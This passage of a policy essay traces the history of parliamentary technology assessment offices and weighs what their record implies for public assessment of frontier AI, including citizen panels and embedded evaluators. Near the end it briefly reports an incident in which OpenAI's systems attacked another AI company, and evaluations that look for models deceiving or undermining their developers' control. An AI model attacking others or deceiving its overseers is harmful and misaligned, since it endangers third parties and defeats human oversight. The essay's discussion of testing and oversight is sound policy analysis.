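Some Republicans also supported the office. Amo Houghton, a New York congressman who had run the glass company Corning, led an attempt to keep a smaller version of it within the Library of Congress. The House voted for his plan, but the Senate rejected a separate proposal to save the office. The final bill contained only enough money to shut the office down, and the office closed on 29 September 1995.

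Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could revive the office simply by funding it. Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, tried for years to persuade his colleagues to do so. In 2018 the House voted down an amendment that would have provided $2.5 million. A year later the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million, but the final budget did not include the money. The National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked to study the question, recommended strengthening existing bodies instead.

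The main one is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It tried out technology assessment in 2002 with a study of biometrics at the border, and has done such studies regularly since 2008. In 2019 it set up a separate science and technology team, which grew to more than 100 people. According to EPTA, its recent work includes a 2026 scan of three trends that could affect society.

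The GAO has restored a good part of what Congress lost when the OTA closed, though Congress still has no office whose only job is to look ahead at technology. The GAO relies on experts, as the OTA did, and does not use lay panels. It is also much safer from closure than the OTA was, because Congress would have to give up its own auditor to abolish it. A later Congress could still quietly shrink the GAO's technology team.

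### Flanders, three weeks before Denmark

On 24 October 2011, three weeks before the Danish budget agreement, the leadership of the Flemish parliament in Belgium decided to close the parliament's technology assessment institute by the end of 2012. The parliament had founded the institute by decree in 2000. Members of parliament held eight of the 16 seats on the institute's board, and one of them chaired it. The institute's methods included consensus conferences.

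The Flemish parties, unlike the Danish ones, had discussed the matter for almost a year. In November 2010 they set up a working group on three of the institutes attached to parliament, including one on peace and one on children's rights. According to EPTA, the Green representative walked out in May 2011, complaining that the group was too prejudiced and too quick to conclude that institutes should close. The others decided that parliament should not pay for research that somebody else could do better. They suggested that a committee of politicians and scientists might give the advice instead, as in Catalonia, but dropped the idea within months.

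In July 2012 the Flemish government moved technology assessment research, along with much of its budget, to VITO, a large technological research institute. Staff could choose to transfer and apply their experience there. Flemish technology assessment therefore kept its public funding but was no longer attached to parliament. The Danish foundation kept trying to work with the Folketing after losing its core grant.

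Flemish politicians closed their institute only a few years after it received a favourable evaluation, so a good evaluation might not have saved the Danish Board either.

In *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies*, Delvenne, Charlier and colleagues explain the closure of the Flemish office partly through party politics. In the 1980s the Flemish government promoted new technology as a way to make the region richer and more self-confident. Socialists and trade unions objected that it was ignoring the social effects, and the first Flemish assessment body was a concession to them. The paper argues that technology assessment never became as neutral as its practitioners like to think. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain the timing well, since the socialists were part of the Flemish government in 2011. The Danish Board also closed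 while its former political supporters were in government.

The same article describes the French-speaking region of Wallonia, where politicians repeatedly planned an office but never opened one. An advisory council took on technology assessment in 1994, completed four studies and gave up in 2002 because neither parliament nor government had asked it for an assessment. Two ministers announced a new institute in 2011, then spent about two years disagreeing over whether it should serve Wallonia alone or all French-speaking Belgians. A decree was ready in 2014, but parliament dissolved before the committees could pass it.

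### The offices that lasted

Five other European offices have outlasted the Danish Board, and EPTA's *Full Members* lists all their countries. The table compares them with the three that closed. The budget figures are approximate, and all but the OTA's date from around 2012.

| Office | Legal basis | Budget | Client | Lay panels | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, United States (1972) | Own act | $22 million (1995) | Congress | None | No funding since 1995 |
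| The Board, Denmark (1986) | Own act | €1.4 million | Parliament, government, public | Often | Closed in 2012, private successor |
| Flemish institute (2000) | Own decree | Paid for 4–6 researchers | Flemish parliament, public | Sometimes | Closed in 2012, research moved |
| TAB, Germany (1990) | Parliament's rules of procedure, plus a contract | €2 million | Bundestag | Rarely | Active |
| POST, United Kingdom (1989) | Decision of parliament | Under €1 million | Both houses | Rarely | Active |
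| Rathenau Instituut, Netherlands (1986) | Ministerial decree | €5 million | Parliament, government, public | Sometimes | Active |
| TA-SWISS, Switzerland (1992) | Federal research act | €1–2 million | Parliament, public | Sometimes | Active |
| Norwegian Board of Technology (1999) | Government decree | €1–2 million | Parliament, government, public | Sometimes | Active |

Surprisingly, a strong legal basis seems to have helped little. All three offices that closed had their own act or decree from a legislature. TAB, by contrast, works under a clause in the Bundestag's rules and a contract that expires every few years. The same research institute in Karlsruhe has run it since 1990, but has had to compete for each new contract. POST began on private donations because the government would not pay for it, and parliament took over the funding a few years later.

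Offices without a permanent legal basis may have survived because they had to keep their supporters. The Bundestag has to decide every few years whether it still wants TAB's services under the contract, and POST had to convince members of its value before it received public money. The Danish Board had a permanent act and did not have to win support in this way, which fits Maja Horst's suggestion that its success as an institution led it to lose active support. But the political support may have come first, if German and British politicians liked their offices from the start and therefore saw no need for a special law.

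Giving politicians seats on the board did not protect an office either. Members of Congress filled the OTA's entire governing board, and members of the Flemish Parliament held half the seats on their institute's board. Serving on a board shows a few politicians how useful an office is, but it does not persuade the party leaders who decide the budget.

An office's survival may depend more on whose budget it comes out of. The OTA and the Flemish institute belonged to legislatures that wanted to trim their own organisations. The Rathenau Instituut and TA-SWISS are connected to national academies, so a parliament trying to reduce its own running costs would not look there first. Yet the Bundestag pays for TAB and the British parliament pays for POST, and both have lasted more than 35 years. The Danish Board was funded through a ministry, and that did not protect it.

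The offices that closed and those that survived do not differ consistently in size or in their use of lay panels. The Danish grant was about as large as the budgets in Norway and Switzerland. The OTA closed without using a lay panel, while the Dutch, Swiss and Norwegian offices have used them and survived. The Norwegian Board is the most interesting comparison because it is the most similar to the Danish one and has the same name, Teknologirådet. Its director, Tore Tennøe, sat on the Danish foundation's first board. Any explanation of the Danish closure based on the Board's size, methods or independence also has to account for why Norway kept its own board.

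Luck could explain the whole pattern of closures and survivals. Up to 2026 the eight offices had existed for a combined total of about 235 years, and three had closed, or roughly one closure for every 80 years of operation. If every office ran that same small risk each year, whatever its legal form or budget, about two thirds would survive for 30 years, which is close to the five of eight that are still open. These figures are therefore not evidence that any feature in the table made a difference, but they don't rule it out.

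Cases in which an office narrowly avoided closure would be more useful for explaining survival than a longer list of survivors. In 1988 a coalition agreement saved the Danish Board from abolition. Its legal position was stronger by 2011, but no party then made keeping it a condition of a deal.

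## What have technology assessment bodies done on AI?

From 2024 to 2026, technology assessment bodies mostly asked citizens about AI in everyday life, such as in schools and public services, and left its role in biological weapons and cyberattacks to experts. None of their known projects put frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, before a lay panel. (EPTA has 24 members, and some of their work appears only in their own languages, so a small panel would be easy to miss.)

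### A weekend in Nyborg

The most thorough Danish public deliberation on AI was a hearing in Nyborg on 3 and 4 February 2024. TrygFonden, a charitable foundation, started it and organised it with the digital ministry, the polling firm Verian, the political scientist Kasper Møller Hansen and a research centre at the University of Southern Denmark. TrygFonden's *Afrapportering på folkehøring* (2024) does not list the old Board's successor, Democracy X, among the organisers, so the hearing was not the work of a technology assessment body.

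It was a deliberative poll, a method that Texas electricity companies had used in the 1990s. More than 25,000 Danes received a first questionnaire, and 356 of them came to Nyborg. They read a briefing beforehand, then discussed work, welfare, digital security, and media and democracy in groups of up to 20. Each group wrote questions for panels of researchers and representatives of organisations. The participants answered questionnaires at recruitment, on arrival and at the end.

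At recruitment, the participants' opinions on AI were close to those of a larger sample of 1,563 Danes. But people in their sixties made up 24 per cent of the participants, compared with 14 per cent of adult Danes, and only 19 per cent of participants came from the region around Copenhagen, where 32 per cent of adults live. TrygFonden also acknowledges that too few people from ethnic minorities took part.

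The share of participants who called themselves supporters of AI rose from 68 per cent at recruitment to 80 per cent on arrival and 88 per cent at the end, so 12 of the 20 points came before the group discussions began. By the time they arrived, most had read the briefing, and nine in ten had talked about AI with people they knew. The share who expected AI to produce new kinds of misinformation that make it harder to tell true from false also rose, from 80 to 91 per cent.

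The consultancy Operate, which wrote the report for TrygFonden, also measured how secure people felt about AI on a five-point index. Those who felt most secure at recruitment felt less secure afterwards, and those who felt least secure felt more secure. Operate took this as a sign that conversation brings Danes closer together. Some of this convergence would probably have happened anyway, because people with an extreme score on one questionnaire tend to score nearer the average on the next.

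At the end, 84 per cent of participants disagreed that AI development should be paused, although more than 80 per cent wanted laws to limit the use of AI. This is weak evidence of what informed Danes would think about pausing the most powerful models. Many participants may have taken the question to be about Denmark, since the four themes were about AI in Danish society and 91 per cent thought the country risked falling behind if it did not use the technology. They also answered in early 2024, when models could do much less.

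Each participant could send the digital ministry up to three recommendations. Over a third were about teaching people to understand AI and think critically about it, and giving everyone an equal chance to do so. Another 14 per cent concerned responsibility and regulation. The ministry had helped to organise the event, so the participants had the kind of client David Guston thought a panel needs. The report came out the same month as the event, too early to show what the ministry did with the recommendations.

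### Ninety minutes in class

Democracy X ran its own project, a "national youth dialogue", with the Data Ethics Council, which advises the Danish state, and TrygFonden was again a partner. In spring 2024 Democracy X planned a five-hour Sunday workshop for young people on friendship, school and ChatGPT. It advertised through youth organisations, boarding schools and social media, but cancelled the event because so few signed up. The organisers then took the discussion to schools, as *De unges stemme i samtalen om generativ AI* (Holm, Neuhaus and Bitsch, 2025) describes.

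Between 4 and 29 November 2024, students at upper secondary and vocational schools spent about 90 minutes considering AI in groups of around six. A website, with no moderator, led them through three themes: generative AI at school, deepfakes (realistic fake videos or images of real people), and AI in personal relationships. For each theme, they read some information, watched a video about a dilemma and discussed it, and then each student wrote an answer. Democracy X received 361 responses.

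Holding the discussion in lessons largely avoided self-selection, because bored students took part as well as keen ones. But the report names only six participating schools, and 222 of the 361 responses came from Southern Denmark. The report states clearly that the sample was not intended to be representative.

The students mostly liked using AI for schoolwork. It saved them time and explained difficult texts, though one wrote that using it too much made their brain "far too lazy, very lazy". Most did not want it in their emotional lives and described relationships with a chatbot as fake or cold. Deepfakes were not a big part of their daily lives, but they worried that deepfakes could be used for revenge, bullying and blackmail, the women more than the men. They complained that the rules at school were arbitrary and that some teachers would not or could not discuss AI with them.

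About half the students asked for more knowledge and for a public position on generative AI, and a fifth asked specifically for rules. These figures are less certain than they appear because they depend on how ChatGPT interpreted the students' free-text answers. Holm and colleagues used it to sort the answers into themes and count how many agreed with each conclusion. One class sent a single joint answer, which the researchers counted eight times so that each of its students would have equal weight. Checking a sample of the answers by hand would show how far to trust the counts.

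The report was mainly for teachers, students, schools, children's organisations and researchers, so no public body had to answer it. On 31 July 2025, half a year after it came out, Democracy X asked to appear before the Folketing's Children and Education Committee to discuss generative AI. The committee's papers include Holm and colleagues' report with that request. Any Danish citizen or organisation can ask for such an audience, so the request does not show that anyone in parliament listened. In 2006, the old Board made a similar approach for its brain research panel and got the panel a meeting.

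### An AI psychologist for Norway

The Norwegian Board of Technology held a smaller workshop on AI in public services. EPTA's *Citizen Workshop* (2025) dates the workshop's report to June 2025. The Board invited 26 randomly selected people and divided them into five groups, each with a moderator from its staff. The workshop was part of one of the Board's strategic initiatives, so the Board presumably paid for it from its ordinary budget.

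The staff had written three stories about possible future services: a digital companion for pregnant women, a personalised AI psychologist, and a system that predicts which young people need help so that the authorities can step in. Invented cases let people discuss an AI psychologist without knowing how a language model works, but they also limit what participants can object to. Someone who thought that the state should not rely on foreign AI companies at all would have had to raise it while discussing one of these services.

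The participants were positive overall and gave the authorities eight pieces of advice. They wanted strong privacy protection, simpler services, equal access, and solutions shared between municipalities. They thought the state should start where mistakes would do little harm, be cautious with predictions about people, and spend any savings on better services. They said AI could supplement professionals but not always replace them.

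Most of this is sensible, and a competent civil servant might have written much of it without the workshop. The advice on predictions and on savings is more useful, because a ministry might be tempted to do the opposite. But the participants addressed public authorities in general, so it is hard to say who should have replied.

None of the three events was a consensus conference. The participants in Nyborg questioned experts but gave their conclusions individually, the Danish students met no experts, and the Norwegians agreed on advice about cases someone else had chosen.

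### Biological weapons

In Germany, at the defence committee's initiative, the Bundestag's research committee asked TAB, the parliament's technology assessment office, to study whether AI could make biological weapons easier to produce. The project ran from September 2024 to April 2026, according to EPTA's *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*. The research committee approved the report on 8 July 2026, and members of the Bundestag discussed it in public with experts the same day.

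TAB's *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, a summary of the results, covers the worries that chatbots might teach people what they need to know, that specialised biological models might help them design toxins or pathogens, and that automated laboratories might reduce the skill they need.

The evidence on the first worry is mixed. Several language models beat human experts on written tests of relevant knowledge. In one study, students with little or no background in biology approached or passed expert level when they used several models together. But an attacker also has to do the work in a laboratory. The first large experiment in real laboratories gave inexperienced students basic tasks of the kind needed to produce a fairly simple virus, and models from mid-2025 helped them no more than ordinary internet tools did. TAB therefore thinks it unlikely, on current data, that AI substantially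 lowers the barriers for people with little specialist knowledge. It leaves the question open for those who know more, such as doctoral students in biology.

This was a careful reading of the evidence, but some of the evidence was already out of date at the hearing. By July 2026, developers had replaced the models tested in the laboratory experiment with stronger ones. TAB expected this and suggested repeating such experiments, possibly at regular intervals.

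The report also lists options for politicians. The EU could require companies that make DNA to screen orders and customers for danger, and governments could make developers control access to powerful biological design models. An expert advisory panel could reassess the risks as the technology changes, and measures could be tightened or relaxed according to its findings. TAB also suggests working with AI companies to recognise users with malicious intent.

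#### What TAB could see

TAB worked as it usually does, from public knowledge and papers it commissioned from experts, and did not test models itself. This was a serious limitation here, though it might be enough for a study of food irradiation, because toxicologists publish their measurements. In the full report, the Bundestag's *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), Harald König observes that outsiders can hardly check the studies of whether AI helps people plan an attack. The researchers often withheld the tasks, the original data or the qualifications of the experts who marked the answers, usually for security reasons.

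These reasons may well be good, since a published list of tasks could help an attacker. But an office that sees only what researchers publish can report that the studies disagree without being able to find out why. Access to the models would have helped only partly, because TAB would still have needed volunteers, a laboratory and permission to run its own experiments, and few parliamentary offices have the money for that.

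### Cyberattacks and agents

The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, began an assessment of AI in cybersecurity in May 2026. Its analysts planned to examine how AI has changed what attackers can do, how defenders use it, what difficulties they face and which policies might help. The description in EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment* gives 2026 as the end date and does not mention testing models.

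GAO had already published a short paper on misuse, *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), which warned that "no current generative AI systems are immune" to it, even with safeguards, and that many kinds of attack on such systems work. The warning covers all current systems, including frontier AI. The paper was a briefing on a known problem, and the new assessment should go further by examining what the government can do.

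Several offices have also taken up AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only producing text or images. Hille's *Large Action Models* (2025), a short profile published by TAB, covers agents that operate digital applications for their users. Three months later, ÖAW-ITA, a research institute in Vienna, gave the Austrian parliament a six-page briefing, *KI-Agenten* (2025), produced with the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB. The briefing describes agents as able to pursue goals without close human supervision. TAB has since started a full study of the potential and risks of agents, and EPTA lists the study among its members' new projects.

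It is reasonable to give politicians an early, short note on a coming development and follow it with a long study if they are interested, but the study can come too late. TAB's study of biological weapons took 22 months from its start to the committee's approval. At that pace, a study of AI agents would describe systems that most users had already abandoned.

EPTA's members have produced one joint report on AI in these years. It covered the challenges AI poses for democracy, and 19 members contributed. They presented it in the Norwegian parliament on 21 October 2024, according to TAB's *Artificial intelligence and democracy*. EPTA (2025) released the next joint report, on energy, in Paris, and the November 2026 conference was about urban transport.

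The offices use AI themselves. Their directors compared experiences in April 2026, as EPTA's *Directors' Meeting in Thessaloniki 2026* (2026) records. The Norwegian Board has been testing AI assistants in its own work since September 2025, according to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence in Technology Assessment*. This gives staff some sense of what the tools can do, but ordinary customers cannot see how a model behaves without its safeguards or study an unreleased model.

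### How much of this concerns frontier AI?

The table sorts the main projects by how directly they address the most serious risks, including mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI.

| Project | Who did the judging | Subject | Link to the most serious risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyborg hearing, 2024 | 356 citizens | Work, welfare, digital security, media and democracy | One question about a pause |
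| EPTA joint report, 2024 | 19 member offices | AI and democracy | Indirect |
| Danish youth dialogue, 2024 | 361 students | School, deepfakes, relationships | None |
| Norwegian workshop, 2025 | 26 citizens | Public services | None |
| TAB, biological weapons, 2026 | Staff and commissioned experts | Misuse of AI in biology | Direct |
| GAO, cybersecurity, begun 2026 | Staff analysts | AI in attack and defence | Direct |
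| TAB, AI agents, under way | Staff analysts | Potential and risks of agents | Depends on its scope |

Nearly all the students had used ChatGPT, which runs on models from one of the leading developers, and becoming dependent on such a product is a real concern. But they discussed how people should use existing models, not whether companies should build much more powerful ones or what tests those should have to pass first. The same is true of Democracy X's 2026 citizen labs on a public-service AI assistant.

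There are reasonable grounds for choosing such subjects. A Norwegian municipality may have to decide whether to buy an AI counselling service, while neither Norway nor Denmark has a company that trains frontier models. Citizens also know a good deal about schools and hospitals. But these reasons have limits, because Denmark votes on EU rules for the most powerful models and would suffer from a pandemic or a large cyberattack wherever it began. In 1987 the Board asked a panel about gene technology before the technology had reached most Danes.

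The expert studies also have a gap. The German and American projects are mainly about people misusing AI. Whether developers could lose control of a system that pursues its own aims is not a main question in any of the published descriptions, although TAB's study of agents may address it.

TAB warned that restricting access to biological design models could hold back medical research and the development of countermeasures, and that politicians would have to weigh this very carefully. Biologists can estimate both the danger and the setback to medicine, but deciding how much medical progress to give up for a smaller chance of a catastrophe is not really a technical question. The Danish Board used to give this kind of question to a lay panel, but TAB proposed an advisory panel of experts to help with it.

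## What does the record imply for permanent public assessment of frontier AI?

At the end of 2026, the companies that build frontier models still do most of the assessment. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's new model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's own rules. This means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

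Government institutes test some models too. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British institutes, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as release candidates.

Since the autumn, companies have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. On 29 September several agreed to use "independent auditors" in a voluntary accord signed at the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). President Trump said he was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it. In October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's.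 OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, including METR, as described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

OpenAI's terms are narrower than its chief executive had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complaining that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations.

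All these assessors are experts, and most need a company's permission to do their work.

### What could a lay panel add?

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. Estimating that risk is a job for specialists, but calling it low is partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Someone who gains little from the technology might set a different limit.

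A lay panel could also consider what the models are for. It could ask whether companies should use AI to build more powerful AI, who should have access to a model too dangerous for general release, and who should pay when a model causes harm. The Board looked for questions like these in the 1980s and 1990s, and evaluators have no special authority to answer them.

Opinion polls provide some of this information at lower cost. In a September poll reported by The Straits Times, 55 per cent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development. But the figure doesn't show how much they wanted to slow it or what they would give up to do so. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls give only broad indications of what the public thinks of different proposals. A panel would have time to hear about the possible consequences of slowing development, such as a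 delayed medicine or a stronger foreign competitor, before answering.

A citizen panel could not test a model over two weekends. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six specialists will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Citizens could still ask whether anyone had run such a test and what its weaknesses were.

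### Who wants a public office for AI?

Most current proposals for public technology assessment of AI are American and would create or strengthen an office of experts. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* calls the OTA the most obvious missing piece in Congress's support. It cites Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress, as pointing out that American legislators have to write laws themselves, while civil servants do more of the drafting in parliamentary systems. Few members of Congress or their staff know the latest science. This is a good argument for expert help, but it applies less well to Denmark, which has a parliamentary system.

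*Tech Policy Could Be Smarter and Less Partisan*, an essay republished by Bunk, suggests that the OTA could have warned about generative AI before ChatGPT appeared. It may have been able to, but its reports typically took two years, so it would have had to start one by late 2020. The GAO already had a technology assessment team by then, so the lack of a dedicated office was not the whole problem.

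A Harvard report, *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), considers how to build a modern office for Congress, including the political support it would need. A more modest 2026 bill would write the GAO's existing team into law. The *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) from NSCEB, a biotechnology commission that Congress set up, presents the team as an unbiased source of analysis for all congressional offices.

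None of these proposals depends on lay panels. Advocates of citizen deliberation make the main case for those. One example is Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to put community assemblies and a global citizens' discussion "at the heart of international AI governance". The Danish record is only partly relevant here, because the campaign doesn't propose a national board with a yearly grant.

### Money without permission

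The Danish evidence for a core grant is fairly good. The Board began its project on ageing without a client, whereas its successor has had hardly any surplus to spend on topics it chose itself.

This lesson applies strongly to frontier AI, because evaluators now depend on the companies for access and scope. OpenAI's agreements with evaluators set out what each will study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities, but only within one large training run and the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

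More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and for their payment not to depend on their findings. A public grant would meet the second condition easily. When Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it acknowledged that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

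Public funding does not give an assessment body access to companies' information. The Danish Board had no legal right to demand such information, but on topics like food irradiation or road pricing it could usually rely on published research. A public body assessing frontier AI would need that right, or an agreement with someone who has access. Otherwise it could be free to choose its topics and still learn little that was not already public.

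### Who would have to reply?

The contrast between Texas and Boston suggests that a panel does better when a decision-maker has asked for its advice. There is weaker evidence that requiring decision-makers to reply also helps. The Danish Act imposed no such duty, so we cannot tell from Denmark's experience whether one would have helped, and British Columbia's promise of a referendum was a much stronger commitment than a written reply.

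The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* reports the end of a three-month panel in November 2026. About 150 citizens gave 23 recommendations to a named recipient, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. The Commission says the recommendations will feed into its work, which is easier to promise than a reply to each one with reasons for any rejections. *Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns about AI.

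A Danish panel on frontier AI would probably do best to report to the minister who negotiates the EU's rules on it. Ministers already seek a mandate from the Folketing's European committee before important negotiations, so the panel could report to both the minister and the committee before they meet. The minister could then explain in writing where the Danish position differed from the panel's. This would take little work and leave the politicians free to disagree.

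But companies make many of the important decisions, and a national parliament can't easily compel a foreign company to answer a lay panel. Evaluators face a similar problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Mowshowitz quotes a useful provision of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish some of what employees tell it, but it may report a refusal. A public body could likewise report when ministers do not reply.

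### Evaluation and political support

Regular independent evaluation is easy to transfer to frontier AI, because it depends little on the technology being assessed. The record gives little reason to think it would save a body from closure, since the Flemish institute closed after a favourable evaluation. It is valuable for finding out whether the panels work, using cheap checks before and after each conference, which the Danish Board could have made.

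An evaluator could check the expert claims a panel had accepted much sooner for frontier AI than for the Board's panels on gene therapy. If a panel accepted an expert's claim that models would be unable to do something for ten years, an evaluator might discover within months that the expert was wrong.

Legislators' support seems to have been important in the Danish and American closures, although eight offices are too few to separate its effect from luck. The signs of such support in Washington are now mixed. In May 2025, 34 members of the House, all Democrats, endorsed a letter asking for $6 million for a revived OTA, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025), a newspaper about Congress. An office that one party wants and the other only tolerates would be in the same position as the Danish Board after 1985, and the OTA closed when the majority in Congress changed.

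Public worry about AI may help, but it is not the same as support for an assessment office. In the September poll, 73 per cent of Americans feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. People with that fear might prefer a strict law, or a regulator that can stop a company, to a board that writes reports.

### Before the decision

The evidence on timing is among the most consistent. The French and Boston panels met after the main decisions had been made, whereas the Texas companies still had to make their plans.

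Specialists on other technologies have reached a similar view. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) argues that participatory assessment can address different questions in each of the three phases of research and development, and is likely to be valuable for early designs. In AI, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises the practice of testing a model just before its release. By then, the company may have used the model internally for some time. According to Apollo, a test of the final version could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

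The principle therefore transfers well but is harder to follow. Citizens could learn about a power station years ahead because somebody had to apply for planning permission. A company can decide to train a model, or let it help with research, before outsiders know there is anything to discuss. Unless the law made companies disclose their plans, a public body would have to work on decisions that governments make publicly, such as rules on liability.

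### Twelve months against two

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* dates its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to 9 July 2026. By 1 September, 54 days later, OpenAI was describing the safeguards it needed to release Astra. One interval is weak evidence of a trend. As an illustration, the table shows how many new frontier models would appear during assessments of different lengths if a company released one every two months.

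| Assessment | Time | New models from one company |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests | 6 weeks | 0–1 |
| Hearing for the Folketing | 1–2 months | 0–1 |
| European citizens' panel, without preparation | 3 months | 1–2 |
| Apollo's work at OpenAI | 4 months | 2 |
| French conference on GM food | 6 months | 3 |
| Danish consensus conference | About 12 months | 6 |
| TAB's study of biological weapons | 22 months | 11 |

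Three such companies would release 18 new models during one consensus conference. By the time a panel reported on a particular model, many users would have forgotten it.

Experts are not always faster. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the shortest of the new projects, a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. But METR's review of the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later, even though METR had unusually good access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. At the assumed pace, each report would cover one or two new models from a company.

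A slow method is still useful if the question lasts.

| Needs a new answer for each model | Likely to outlast several models |
|---|---|
| Can it help an amateur make a pathogen? | How much medical progress is worth giving up for a smaller chance of a pandemic? |
| Do its safeguards withstand an attack? | Who should pay if safeguards fail? |
| Does it try to deceive its developers? | What evidence should a company have to provide before it uses a model internally? |
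| How much does it speed up AI research? | Should a company need outside permission to automate that research? |

The Danish panels give some support for this division. Politicians still found the 1989 genome panel's warning about discrimination useful when they legislated years later, although the tests had changed a good deal.

Panels could also say in advance what should happen if a model reaches a certain level of ability, and evaluators would then check whether it had. The panel wouldn't have to meet again for every release, but its members would need to understand the possible measurements well enough to choose a sensible level.

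Even when a question is a lasting one, the time to act on it can be short. Companies already use AI to speed up the development of more AI. If a panel spent all of 2027 considering whether they should need permission to do so, it might recommend a rule against a practice that every leading company had by then built its work around. A standing secretariat could save several months by having citizens, reading material and a facilitator ready. It would have to replace the citizens regularly, because people who served for years would become something like specialists.

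### What the experts could not tell the panel

The consensus conference depends on experts answering questions in public. With frontier AI, those who know the most may not be allowed to.

METR had wide access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that its findings depended on redacted material.

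Anthropic argues, with some justification, that some information could help malicious users and that other details, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. But a citizen on a panel would still have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust, whereas the 2003 panel could at least make the economists who appeared before it show their calculations.

The organisers could let a few citizens see secret evidence after a security check. The rest of the public would then have to trust those citizens as well as the evaluators, and the conference would lose much of its openness. Panels would probably do better to discuss questions that do not depend on the secret details. They could also discuss secrecy itself, including how much evidence a company should have to publish before calling a model safe.

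### Companies abroad

When Denmark decided against most irradiated food, it could keep the food out of its shops. It could restrict an AI service in a similar way. But a dangerous model can harm Danes even if no Dane uses it, and a recommendation to the Folketing would not reach the foreign companies that train the most capable models.

This weakens the analogy for the gravest risks but matters much less for others. Denmark can decide what its hospitals buy and how its courts treat damage. It also has a vote in the EU, where foreign companies want to sell their products. A national panel should therefore concentrate on decisions its government can influence.

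In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang propose a global citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments. They compare the race to build AI to a "stag hunt", in which everyone would gain most by cooperating but will act alone if they doubt the others will cooperate. The United States and China, and the companies within them, might all prefer a slower race, but each needs assurance that the rest will slow down too.

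Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Outside evaluators could supply some of the verification, but companies choose the evaluators and define the risk thresholds they use. Landemore and Tang doubt that this would reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They identify a real weakness in the present arrangement, and thresholds are a suitable subject for citizens because setting them means deciding how much danger is acceptable.

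The Danish experience gives less reason to think the assembly would be believed. World Wide Views had no clear effect on the UN negotiations, and the Danish panels drew on trust within one small country. A government that suspects its rival of cheating would want inspectors, and a group of ordinary people may not make it trust those inspectors more.

### When experts disagree

The main expert bodies broadly agreed about the safety of irradiated food, so the panel could concentrate on whether people wanted it. Experts on frontier AI disagree about how dangerous it is. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, although it agreed that the immediate risk was low. Much of the redacted evidence in METR's other study had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it.

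The disagreement extends to participation. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a two-round survey of 29 European AI experts in mid-2024. The first round was designed to identify the subjects they disagreed about most, including the risks of AI and the role of citizens in governing it.

When experts disagree, a panel has to decide whom to believe, which gives more power to the organisers who choose the speakers. That choice already mattered a good deal in 2003. With AI, whether the organisers invite two pessimists and one optimist, or the reverse, could matter more than anything in the reading material.

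Some of the disagreement is about values, though. Two researchers may agree that the evidence is poor and still differ on whether to wait for better evidence before going ahead. Citizens can reasonably take a side on that. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to publish their disagreements with each other and with company staff, and a panel could use these to separate disputes about values from disputes about evidence.

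### What would it cost?

The Board's last full grant was 10.5 million kroner in 2011. That is about 13 million kroner in today's money, or roughly 1.8 million euros, though employing the same number of staff would cost more than that.

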